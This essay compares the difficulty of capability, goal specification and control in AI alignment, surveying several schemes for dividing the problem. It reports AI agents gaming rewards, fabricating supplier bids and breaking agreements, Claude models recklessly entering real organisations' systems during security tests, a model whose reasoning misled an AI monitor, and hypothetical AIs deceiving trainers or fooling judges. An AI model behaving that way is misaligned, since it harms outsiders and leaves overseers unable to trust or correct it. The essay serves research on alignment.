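# Ranking the difficulty of capability, goal specification and control in AI alignment when each depends on the others

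## The three parts of the problem and what a ranking of them claims

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do, and keep doing, what its developers or users intend. Researchers usually divide it into smaller problems, and some claim that one of these is harder than another. Such comparisons usually involve capability, goal specification and control. Capability is what a system can do if it tries, whatever it is trying to do. Goal specification means stating what the system should aim at, in code, examples, feedback or written principles. Control is people's ability to oversee, correct and stop a system, whatever its goals. Capability is not strictly part of alignment, since a very capable system may do nothing its owners intend. But a system can't be useful without it, and people who rank the problems regularly include it.

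Anyone who ranks the three parts by difficulty assumes that each has its own difficulty, which doesn't change as people work on the others. Knowing how developers build AI systems helps explain why someone might doubt this.

### How developers make a model

Most of these systems are language models, which are large neural networks that use very many adjustable numbers ("weights") to turn an input text into an output text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the text better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is a poor assistant. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a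 base model treats an instruction as one more piece of text to complete. If you ask it to list the unpaid invoices, it may well write the next sentence of your email instead.

Post-training turns the base model into something that follows instructions. Developers begin with demonstrations, each of them a request paired with a good answer. InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, learned from roughly 13,000 that people had written; later systems often use millions, many of them machine-made. After that comes reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the quantity that this stage tries to make as large as possible, in slightly different notation, as

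$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, q for a prompt drawn from a collection D, o for an output the model π gives in reply, and r(o) for the score of that output. The objective is to find the weights that give the highest average score over many prompts and outputs.

The reward function r takes an output and returns a number. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), this number can come from measures of success at a task, scores for human preference, violations of constraints, or answers that a machine can check. To score human preference, the developer has people rank answers and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Its prediction then serves as the reward. For mathematics or code, a program can compare the output with a reference answer without using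 human opinion at that step.

Training increases whatever number the function returns, which may not be what the developer wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, collects examples. A program that learned to play Tetris paused the game just before losing, because the scoring did not penalize a game that never ended. Another system, asked to design a rail network where trains do not crash, stopped all the trains.

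Finally, developers can turn a trained model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment account, and letting it work through a task in many steps.

### An agent that keeps a company's books

Suppose a company has such an agent manage its accounts. The agent matches payments to invoices, records expenses, pays suppliers and closes the books each month.

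Whether it can do this at all is a question of capability. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks spread over ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month. A typical task required the model to find and read seven or eight files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria that accountants had written for a good answer. Each model tried each task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once, or more than 2.6% fully right every time. Developers have released stronger models since, but the gap between those two figures shows that a model able to do a task may not do it reliably, as a company needs it to.

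Even if the agent is capable enough, its owners still have to tell it what they want, and "leave us with as much money as possible at the end of the year" is not an adequate instruction. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run a similar experiment with a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the score as the money balance at the end of a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182. Along the way, the model fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A live business might have gone differently, but a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation when the model set a record. The fault may lie in the score, which counts a refund only as a loss, or in the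 model's training, which should have taught it the norms that any honest bookkeeper takes for granted. The answer depends on what is meant by "the goal", and people who divide up the alignment problem do not all define it the same way.

Control concerns whether the finance director can then discover the invented bid, reverse the payment, change how the agent behaves and, if necessary, cut off its access to the bank. Judging whether the agent's work is acceptable is the part of control called oversight. The company needs control even if it has stated its goals very carefully, because training is imprecise. Anthropic gives this reason in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model knowing, and people must be able to notice and correct this.

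### Why people rank the parts

The most practical reason to rank the three parts is that researchers and money are scarce. If stating goals is the main obstacle, a funder should support people who study human values and how to write them down; if control is, the money should go to monitoring and to reliable ways of stopping a system. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, uses a ranking this way in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that directing a very capable AI toward any goal is harder than choosing the goal, and complains that almost nobody works on the technical problems he thinks are central. In a sequel, he reviewed the research proposals of the time to explain why he thought the field was neglecting those problems.

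People also rank the three parts to make forecasts. Someone who believes the hardest part is far from solved and dangerous capability is near will expect things to go badly. Much of Soares's pessimism follows this reasoning.

A ranking can also help people decide which news should change their minds. Language models have become good at answering moral questions, which should encourage someone who thinks the main difficulty is conveying human values to a machine. Soares said in advance that it would not encourage him, because he thinks the main difficulty lies elsewhere. He did name things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence. He also conceded that people have already seen most of the warning evidence he expects, so those who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. Rankings should be examined closely because people who use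 one to decide which evidence to discount will be slow to correct it if it is wrong.

### What "harder" can mean

Saying that one problem is harder than another can mean that it takes more work, that people are less likely to solve it (by some date or ever), or that they will solve it later. In alignment, these meanings can easily lead to different rankings, though in ordinary talk people often treat them as the same without harm.

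Suppose that making the company's agent reliable would take 1,000 researcher-years, and that working out what the owners, the auditors and the tax office require of it, and writing this down in usable form, would take 50. Measured by work, capability is then twenty times harder than goal specification. But customers pay for reliability, so 2,000 people are working on it, while two are working on the statement of goals. If their labour simply adds up, reliability will take six months and the statement of goals 25 years. If the company plans to switch the agent on in two years, the statement of goals is far less likely to be ready, even though it requires less work.

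A solution that comes late need not be unlikely, either. The company cannot finish testing its controls on an agent until the agent is built, so the last test will come at the end even if it takes only a week and is almost certain to succeed.

Soares draws a distinction of this kind about his own views. He is pessimistic about alignment because so few people are working on the hard parts, and because they probably have to master the subject before they get much practice with the systems it is about. Many readers, he writes, suppose he is pessimistic because he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He calls that flatly false, and doubts that alignment is very different in kind from scientific problems people have mastered before. Readers can make the same mistake with almost anybody's ranking if they take pessimism for a measure of technical difficulty.

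Which sense matters depends on how the ranking is used. A forecaster wants probabilities and dates. A funder wants to know how much difference more effort would make, which none of the three senses gives directly. In the invented case, adding 48 people to the statement of goals would cut the time needed from 25 years to one, while adding them to the work on reliability would save about four days. So even a correct claim that one part is the hardest isn't enough to show that the money should go there.

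### Why the difficulties may not stay fixed

The example simplifies by assuming that each part takes a fixed amount of work, so that specifying the goals takes 50 researcher-years no matter how the agent turns out. The problem for any ranking of these parts is that the work each one takes may depend on what happens with the others.

A capable model may help to state the goals. Anthropic says that several Claude models commented on drafts of the constitution and in many cases supplied first-draft text. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's accompanying announcement, Claude also uses the document to produce training material for later models, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic has reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training on model-written documents about the constitution, or on model-written stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment,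 and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These are a developer's findings about its own models, and they do not measure how much human labour the help replaced. But they make it unlikely that stating goals is equally difficult with and without a capable model. A more capable model could also make the task harder, because it may find more ways to raise its score without doing what anyone wanted. Anthropic warns that methods which work today might fail as models become more capable.

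How well a model can be checked depends on its own abilities and on the checker's. The accounting test shows how a capable checker can help. Experts wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and another AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the answers against them. Benchek and colleagues found that its verdicts matched the majority view of three human experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. With a checker like that, a company could review far more than a finance director has time to read. Yet the grader saw only the final answers, so it could have missed an invented bid in an earlier step. Greater ability in the model being checked also makes checking harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and an agent's behaviour in a spot check it recognises is poor evidence of how it behaves during the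 rest of the year.

Progress on one part can also change what the others have to achieve. Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight above its other values, because people cannot yet verify that those values are good. It admits that it may be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could verify Claude's values better. If developers could specify goals well and confirm that they had succeeded, control would therefore have less to do. Better control can also reduce how precisely goals need to be specified. A company that can reverse any payment within a day can tolerate a less precise statement of what it wants than one whose payments are final.

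People who divide the problem often recognise that its parts depend on each other. Grey and Segerie sensibly separate failures to specify what is wanted from failures of the trained system to pursue it, because the remedies look different, but they add that in reality the two "often interact and amplify each other". A division can be useful for organising research even if it is a bad basis for comparing how hard the parts are.

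A ranking can still hold when the parts depend on each other. If one part takes twenty times as much work as another, a discovery that halves the work on the harder part does not change their order. Whether a ranking holds depends on how large the dependence is and in which direction it runs.

### What a judge of a ranking has to do

There are four steps. Their order matters, because each relies on the answer to the one before.

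1. Choose a division and say where its lines run. If "the goal" means the words the company wrote down, the vending-machine agent's conduct may count as a failure to specify the goal. If it means whatever the trained agent actually pursues, the same conduct may count as a failure of training.

2. Say what difficulty means (work, chance of success or date) and what one holds fixed: which model, which deadline, and which of the other problems one supposes already solved. Stating goals to an agent that botches most month-end tasks is one problem. Stating them to an agent that can interview the owners and draft the instructions itself is another.

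3. Test each pair of parts for dependence, in both directions. Three parts make three pairs and so six questions, such as whether a more capable agent makes goals easier to state, and whether better-stated goals reduce the need for control. Two parts are separable if the difficulty of each is the same whether or not the other is solved.

4. Only then check the ranking itself. Where the parts are separable, or the dependence between them is too weak to reverse their order, the ranking can stand as its author stated it. Where the dependence is strong enough to reverse it, the ranking holds only under the conditions fixed in the second step, and its author has to state them.

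## Dividing the problem into capability, goals and control

Dividing a problem saves work only if people can then solve the pieces more or less independently. The essay *My decomposition of the alignment problem* explains this in terms of search. If two pieces each have 100 candidate solutions and can be solved separately, there are 200 candidates to examine. If the right choice for one depends on the choice for the other, there are 10,000 pairs. Whether the pieces are independent is a fact about the problem, so dividing it where it is convenient doesn't make them independent.

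The essay also gives the example of an AI's world model, its internal picture of how things work, which is hard to classify as either capability or goal specification. It is part of capability because it helps the AI choose effective actions. But a good world model also contains information about people and what they want, which developers may be able to use to set the AI's goals.

Five well-known schemes divide alignment roughly into capability, goals and control. They put the boundaries in different places, and each leaves something out.

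### What an AI wants and what it is able to do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers how developers could prevent an AI far more intelligent than people from doing harm. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on the book, he sorts the methods into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do, so that it poses no threat whatever its motives are. Motivation selection gives it motives that are benevolent, or at least harmless. A company would be using capability control if it stopped its bookkeeping agent from paying out more than $500 at a time, and motivation selection if it trained the agent to care about dealing honestly with suppliers.

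Capability control includes restrictions that leave an AI's skill unchanged, such as a payment limit, and measures that reduce it, such as replacing the AI with a weaker model. Bostrom calls deliberately weakening an AI "stunting". According to *Superintelligence 13*, from an online reading group on the book, he thinks it is hard to stunt an AI by the right amount, so that it stays useful but can't keep improving itself. His scheme treats capability only as a danger to contain. It leaves out the work of making an AI capable, so it can't be used to judge whether building capability is harder than specifying goals.

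In the 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, makes a similar distinction. Motivation control shapes how an AI evaluates its options, while option control shapes what those options are and how well each would turn out for the AI. In a talk that September, Carlsmith gave the example of an office worker who has a chance to embezzle. The employer relies partly on the worker's honesty, but security also makes the theft less likely to succeed, and the law and the opinion of colleagues make it less attractive. These safeguards don't make the worker less able, so option control need not involve stunting.

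Carlsmith worries that this protection will weaken as AI systems become more powerful relative to people. If the money is lying there and the worker has many ways to take it without being caught, almost any motive to take it is enough to lead to theft. How much option control can achieve therefore depends on capability.

In Carlsmith's version of the problem, people fail if AIs that nobody intended to seek power become the dominant actors on the planet. They solve the problem if they avoid this, build superintelligent agents (AIs vastly better than people at almost every cognitive task) and can safely get the main benefits of those agents' abilities. If they build the agents but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics, they have "handled" the problem without solving it. Carlsmith explicitly does not require a solution to work for still more powerful systems, keep up with reckless competitors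 or last forever. He also does not count it as a loss of control if people voluntarily hand power to AIs.

So solving the problem includes getting useful work out of the system, while handling it does not. Two people who agree on every technical question could still disagree about how hard alignment is because they count different outcomes as success.

### The engineering tasks

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides the problem into three parts by the kind of work developers have to do. Highly reliable agent design means building an agent that pursues whatever goals it is given, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Value specification means giving it beneficial goals. Error tolerance means making an agent that helps its programmers correct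 it, since they will make mistakes.

The boundary between value specification and reliable design is unclear. Soares and Fallenstein imagine scoring an AI by how much diamond exists after it acts. The programmers can define diamond exactly, by its atomic structure. But the AI may come to model the world with quantum physics, in which nothing corresponds neatly to the atoms in the definition, so someone would have to work out what in the AI's model counts as diamond. Soares and Fallenstein treat this problem under reliable design, though it also looks like a difficulty in stating a goal. Moving it to value specification would make specifying goals harder and reliable design easier, without changing the total work. Soares's later claim that directing an AI toward any goal is harder than choosing the goal therefore depends on how such problems are classified.

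The agenda also omits topics for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, so its table of contents does not rank problems by difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that concerned aligned systems in particular and that people could not safely leave to AI. They call program verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, "absolutely crucial", but leave it out because plenty of researchers already work on it. They also leave out general work on capability because the rest of the field was busy with it. Reliable design gets the most space because it offered the most questions that were tractable in 2014.

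Their rule about delegation does imply, however, that greater capability helps with some parts of the problem only if people have already solved another part. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor. But if an AI has an incentive to deceive its programmers, they can't safely ask it to design the error tolerance that would remove the incentive.

Error tolerance also reduces how precisely developers have to state the objective. Taylor and colleagues (2016) make this clearer in a later agenda, where they describe error tolerance as designing systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the stated objective is imperfect.

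In 2018, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed dividing the problem into specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the page for an ICLR conference workshop organised around these categories, describes specification as defining the system's purpose. Robustness is designing the system to withstand disturbances, such as a change in its surroundings or an input unlike those it trained on. Assurance is monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does, before and during operation. For the bookkeeping agent, deciding how it should treat a refund is specification, making sure an unfamiliar invoice format doesn't lead it to pay twice is robustness, and keeping a record that the finance director can inspect is assurance.

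The workshop's organisers put interruptibility under assurance. Their concern is that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. DeepMind researchers had previously used only two categories, specification and robustness, and classed a problem as specification if the agent's reward differed from a hidden measure of what its designers wanted. By that test, an agent that avoids being switched off because it earns more reward that way has a specification problem. The same behaviour moved from goals to control when the researchers added assurance as a third category.

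Assurance also differs from error tolerance, although both are about catching mistakes. Error tolerance is a property of the agent, while assurance is mainly something people do around it. A company might watch its agent closely and understand it well, yet find that it resists every attempt to change it.

DeepMind's categories leave out much of the ordinary work of using AI. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adopts them in a briefing but notes that they don't cover tasks such as fitting an AI system into existing networks and training its operators. The categories also don't include a separate one for capability.

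### Trying to do what people want

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates alignment from competence. He uses "alignment" only for building AI that tries to do what its operators want, and treats whether it succeeds as a question of competence. A bookkeeping agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier is incompetent but still aligned in this sense, while one that skilfully invents a supplier's bid is misaligned. Christiano doesn't much mind which problem is called "alignment", but he wants some term that separates getting AI to try to do what its operators want from problems such as understanding what humans want and "solving philosophy".

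The usual alternative is to define the desired behaviour and then find a way to get it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, preferred Christiano's split partly because it puts the major, urgent difficulty in a single place. But choosing a split for that reason means already having ranked the problems by urgency, so the split is no evidence that the ranking is right.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on alignment for many years, thinks it is crucial and urgent to help people understand their own values better and to defend those values against manipulation by other AIs. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Dai objected that Christiano's split moves both problems into competence and suggests, explicitly or implicitly, that they matter less.

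Christiano agreed that it is bad to use a definition to set priorities implicitly, and withdrew a remark that he disliked broader definitions because they included less urgent problems. He wrote that it was not obvious that alignment should take priority over the problems Dai had named. But he still thought they were different problems, and that people should discuss them separately because they might disagree about their relative importance. He also doubted that he had "moved" the defence against manipulation, since none of the definitions he and others had previously discussed had included it.

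Keeping the problems apart is reasonable, and Christiano's reply defends it well, but the reply gives less support to a ranking that uses the two terms. Suppose the company's owners can't say whether they would rather lose money than pressure a small supplier, and need help thinking it through. Most people would count that help as part of goal specification, but Christiano counts it as competence. If Dai is right about how hard such problems are, competence could turn out to be the harder of the two.

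Another critic pointed out that a well-meaning AI could still mistakenly make a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for its user. A defender of the split between trying and competence thought this possible but surprising, especially if developers had trained the system to be corrigible (to accept correction and shutdown). The critic took this reply as an admission that good intentions weren't enough. The exchange at least shows that the split has no obvious place for control.

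### Success in one part and failure in the next

All these schemes mainly concern AI systems and the people responsible for them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that even complete success in that area would not be enough. He describes several levels at which people have to succeed, and says success at one does not guarantee success at the next: deciding what the AI should be aligned to, building a system that meets this target and showing that it does, and living with the results when many such systems interact with one another and with institutions.

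Großmann supports the step from target to system with results from computer science. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given nontrivial property, and the question can be intractable even for simple neural networks. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results, and narrow objectives may well be achievable under restricted conditions. The results count against a universal guarantee of alignment, but they don't rule out a company being sure that its bookkeeping agent will stay under a payment limit.

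His argument about the last level is easier to illustrate. Suppose thousands of companies tell their agents to pay every bill on the last permitted day. Every agent understands and follows its instructions, and small suppliers run out of cash as a result.

The parts can still be ranked by difficulty even if, as Großmann argues, solving each of them would not be enough to solve the whole problem. Finishing a house's foundations doesn't guarantee a sound roof, but one can still say which takes longer. His argument that AI systems may gradually change the preferences by which people judge them is a bigger problem for a ranking, because deploying a system could then change how hard it is to say what the system should do.

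Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Unless people specify their intentions in advance, they can later describe almost any harm as unintended. Anyone labelling real failures has to deal with this problem.

### One failure under five schemes

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. The tests, built by an outside partner, each gave a model a fictional scenario and a piece of hidden information to retrieve. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The prompts also did not say which systems were out of bounds. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active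 work. The models ran without the security safeguards included in the released versions.

Anthropic changed its mind about what kind of failure the incidents were. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out in July, before the company had found the fourth incident, and judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, one of the company's critics, that Anthropic had told Congress much the same in a letter and later walked this back. At the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The September assessment calls the configuration error the proximate cause and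 says the error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour.

Anthropic revised its assessment after looking more closely at what the models believed. In July, it had largely accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased, because they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless, willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

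The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This suggests that the model was able to tell the system was real, although a copy that hasn't read the earlier context also has less reason to expect a simulation. In a second, more informative experiment, Anthropic restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the system was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So an honest belief that it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation.

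The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly saw that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it discovered its error, though it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to leave a task that had become impossible, but the test gave it no way to exit.

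The table applies each scheme's definitions to the Mythos 5 incident.

| Scheme | The test was open to the internet | The model discounted evidence that the systems were real | The model pursued the task recklessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control and motivation selection | Capability control | Motivation selection, if the model was biased; no clear place for an honest mistake | Motivation selection |
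| Reliable design, value specification and error tolerance | No clear place; a human mistake that an error-tolerant agent should not make worse | Reliable design | Value specification, or error tolerance because of the side effects |
| Specification, robustness and assurance | Assurance | Robustness | Specification |
| Trying and competence | Outside both, since the mistake was the testers' | Competence if the mistake was honest, trying if it was biased | Trying |
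| Motivation control and option control | Option control | Motivation control, if the model was biased; no clear place for an honest mistake | Motivation control |

The schemes differ most in how they classify the model's discounting of the evidence. In DeepMind's terms, it is a robustness failure because the model had not been prepared for a situation like this one. Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In Christiano's terms, nobody can classify the failure without knowing why the model misread the evidence, and finding that out took weeks of experiments.

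The recklessness is easier to classify, but Großmann's warning still applies. The testers surely didn't want the model to harm outsiders, but they hadn't written this down, and they had asked it to break into something. People will blame the prompt if they take the goal to be its text, and the model if they think the goal includes what any sensible tester would want.

A separate incident did not involve the configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. These tests differed from the earlier ones in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to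 an accidental internet connection.

### Counting control failures and goal failures

Whether control or goals appear to cause more trouble in a count of incidents depends on how the incidents are labelled. If each gets a single label, according to its proximate cause, the four Claude incidents give four control failures and no goal failures. If every contributing failure counts, and recklessness is treated as a failure of goals, there are four of each. The names of the categories can also change the count. Carlsmith's terms "motivation control" and "option control" both contain the word "control", so a researcher who goes by names would count every labelled part of the Mythos 5 incident as some sort of control failure under Carlsmith's scheme, but none of it under Christiano's.

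Giving each incident one label is hard to justify. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. They also would not have happened if the models had refused to touch systems that might be real. The choice of label therefore mostly reflects which of these two fixes the person has in mind. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* quotes Diana Kelley, the security chief of a software company, as saying "don't rely on intent, rely on controls." This is sound advice for people who run such tests, but the models' conduct was still a failure.

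Giving each incident a single label will also tend to favour control, because a bad configuration is easier to establish than a bad motive. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. It reported the two alignment issues only at the end of August, from a preliminary investigation, and published its full assessment in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity. A database that relies on companies' first reports will therefore undercount goal failures.

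Counting every failure separately is better, but the failures may not be independent. Anthropic tested whether one of its AI monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. The model's bias would have caused the oversight failure as well, so entering the two failures under separate headings would count one fault twice.

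Even a careful count of failures measures how often they happen, not how hard they are to fix. Sealing a test environment is a known engineering task, though people can still get it wrong, whereas Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. A tally of four control failures to none would suggest that control was the harder problem, but the evidence from these incidents, if anything, suggests it was the easier one.

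The label "goal failure" also doesn't identify the work that remains. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks in which only accepting failure earned a reward. The other skipped these exercises, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), against 4.1 for the released model. The rewards may have encouraged the wrong behaviour, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment, or the model may have learned the wrong lesson from them, which they call a failure of inner alignment. None of the five schemes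 reliably distinguishes the two.

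## Dividing the problem into outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between outer alignment, which concerns the rewards, and inner alignment, which concerns what the model learns from them. Researchers use both terms widely but still disagree about what they mean.

### The objective in training and the objective in the model

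Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because somebody designed it to keep water in the bottle and the cap itself does no searching. Training is an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights. Sometimes the network it produces is one too, for example if the network plans by comparing where different moves would lead. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

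There can therefore be two objectives. The training process uses the base objective to choose between possible models. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the expected reward. The finished model uses the mesa-objective to choose between its own plans. Programmers write the base objective but only influence the mesa-objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

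Grey and Segerie describe a well-known outer alignment failure. Developers wanted an AI to race in a boat-racing game, but they trained it by rewarding its score. It learned to drive in small circles, collecting power-ups and crashing into other boats, because this earned more points than racing. It scored higher than any human player without racing as intended.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner alignment failure with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The programmers want it to reach a door, so the reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. But every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained agent may go to the door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. An agent that does the latter is "pseudo-aligned", meaning its objective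 agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

Inner alignment in this strict sense is a problem only if training produces a mesa-optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when it would. Suppose training has a total of *P* bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. The model will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Training can spend *f(x)* bits on building a model that does *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation, and divide the rest among the *N* situations as ready-made rules. The best choice of *x* is then

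$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f(x)* is *x*². With two kinds of situation, the best *x* is 1, and the model's own search supplies about 0.2% of the optimization in each. With 20 kinds, the best *x* is 10 and the share rises to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues say that their mathematical model makes many questionable assumptions. Still, it gives a reason to expect that training a system to plan is more useful when the work is more varied. A company that wants its bookkeeping agent to handle any situation may be creating an inner alignment problem that a simpler agent wouldn't have.

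### Specification and generalization

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether a real neural network contains an optimizer, because people understand little of what happens inside networks and have no precise definition of "optimizer". Later writers often use a version of the outer/inner distinction that depends less on what is inside the model. They distinguish specification failures, which are mistakes in the stated goal, from generalization failures (or "goal misgeneralization"), in which a model learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong in new situations.

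*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the second kind with an agent trained to play a video game. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, so the goal was correctly specified, but it learned to go to the end of the level because doing so coincided with getting the coin during training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a less clear-cut case, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to pursue collecting keys as well as opening chests.

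*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that outer and inner alignment can fail at the same time, and Grey and Segerie plausibly add that the two failures often amplify each other. Suppose the score for a bookkeeping agent counts refunds only as losses, and the agent has trained only on small refunds. It learns to delay them a little. Given a large refund and more freedom than it had in training, it invents a reason never to pay. Either a better score or more varied training might have prevented this, so there is no good reason to classify the whole failure as only outer or only inner.

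In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), alignment researcher Richard Ngo proposes a test for sorting the clearer cases. The test is to put the trained model in a new environment, without further training, and observe its behavior. If the model is incompetent, the failure is one of capability. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the failure is outer if the original reward function would have given that behavior a high reward, and inner if it would have given a low one. The test correctly classifies the racing boat as an outer failure and the agent that seeks red objects as an inner one.

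Classifying a failure as outer or inner requires knowing what reward the model would have received in a situation that never came up. A program can calculate this when the reward is a game score, but when the reward comes from people's judgments, the answer may depend on how one asks. In an informal quiz, more than ten full-time alignment researchers considered an AI that writes computer code and earns a reward when a human accepts it. The humans judge correctly throughout training, but after release the AI forces people to spend their days accepting useless code. Most of the researchers called this an outer failure. When the story added that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote good code to win the humans' trust, almost all called it an inner failure. But the second story only adds information to the first, so anyone sure that the second is inner should have called the first inner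 or uncertain.

The failure is one of inner alignment if the objective was "useful code, as judged by a human", because the AI learned the wrong thing, and one of outer alignment if it was "a human clicks accept", because the objective was wrong. Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training, so the choice between them depends on a reward that nobody gave. That seems odd, because such a reward cannot have affected the model.

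Ngo therefore prefers to classify failures by their causes. If developers could have prevented the misbehaviour by correcting a few rewards in training, it was an outer failure. If the model tended so strongly towards the wrong goal that hardly any change of rewards would have helped, it was an inner failure. Ngo accepts that this line will move. Rewards currently depend on what a model does, but if developers learn to base them on its internal activity as well, more failures will count as outer. Ngo regards this as an advantage, since making an obscure failure more legible is a step towards fixing it. That's fair, but because the line moves, any comparison of the two difficulties has to specify which training methods are available.

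*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends stating which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. This will at least stop people from misunderstanding each other, although where they draw the boundary will still be their choice.

### Turner's objection to perfect objectives

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) criticizes the plan that the division suggests, which is to write an objective that captures what people want and then train an AI to care only about that objective.

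If a very capable AI searches for whatever scores highest on an objective, the objective must not contain any error that the search would find. Suppose people want diamonds, and the objective is the number of diamonds that an intelligent judge expects a plan to produce. If an AI that cares only about this objective finds a plan that fools the judge into giving a higher estimate, it will prefer that plan to one that makes diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this sort can always be exploited. An AI that cared about diamonds themselves would have no reason to fool the judge. It would not be optimizing the objective, so no objective would have to be safe under unlimited optimization.

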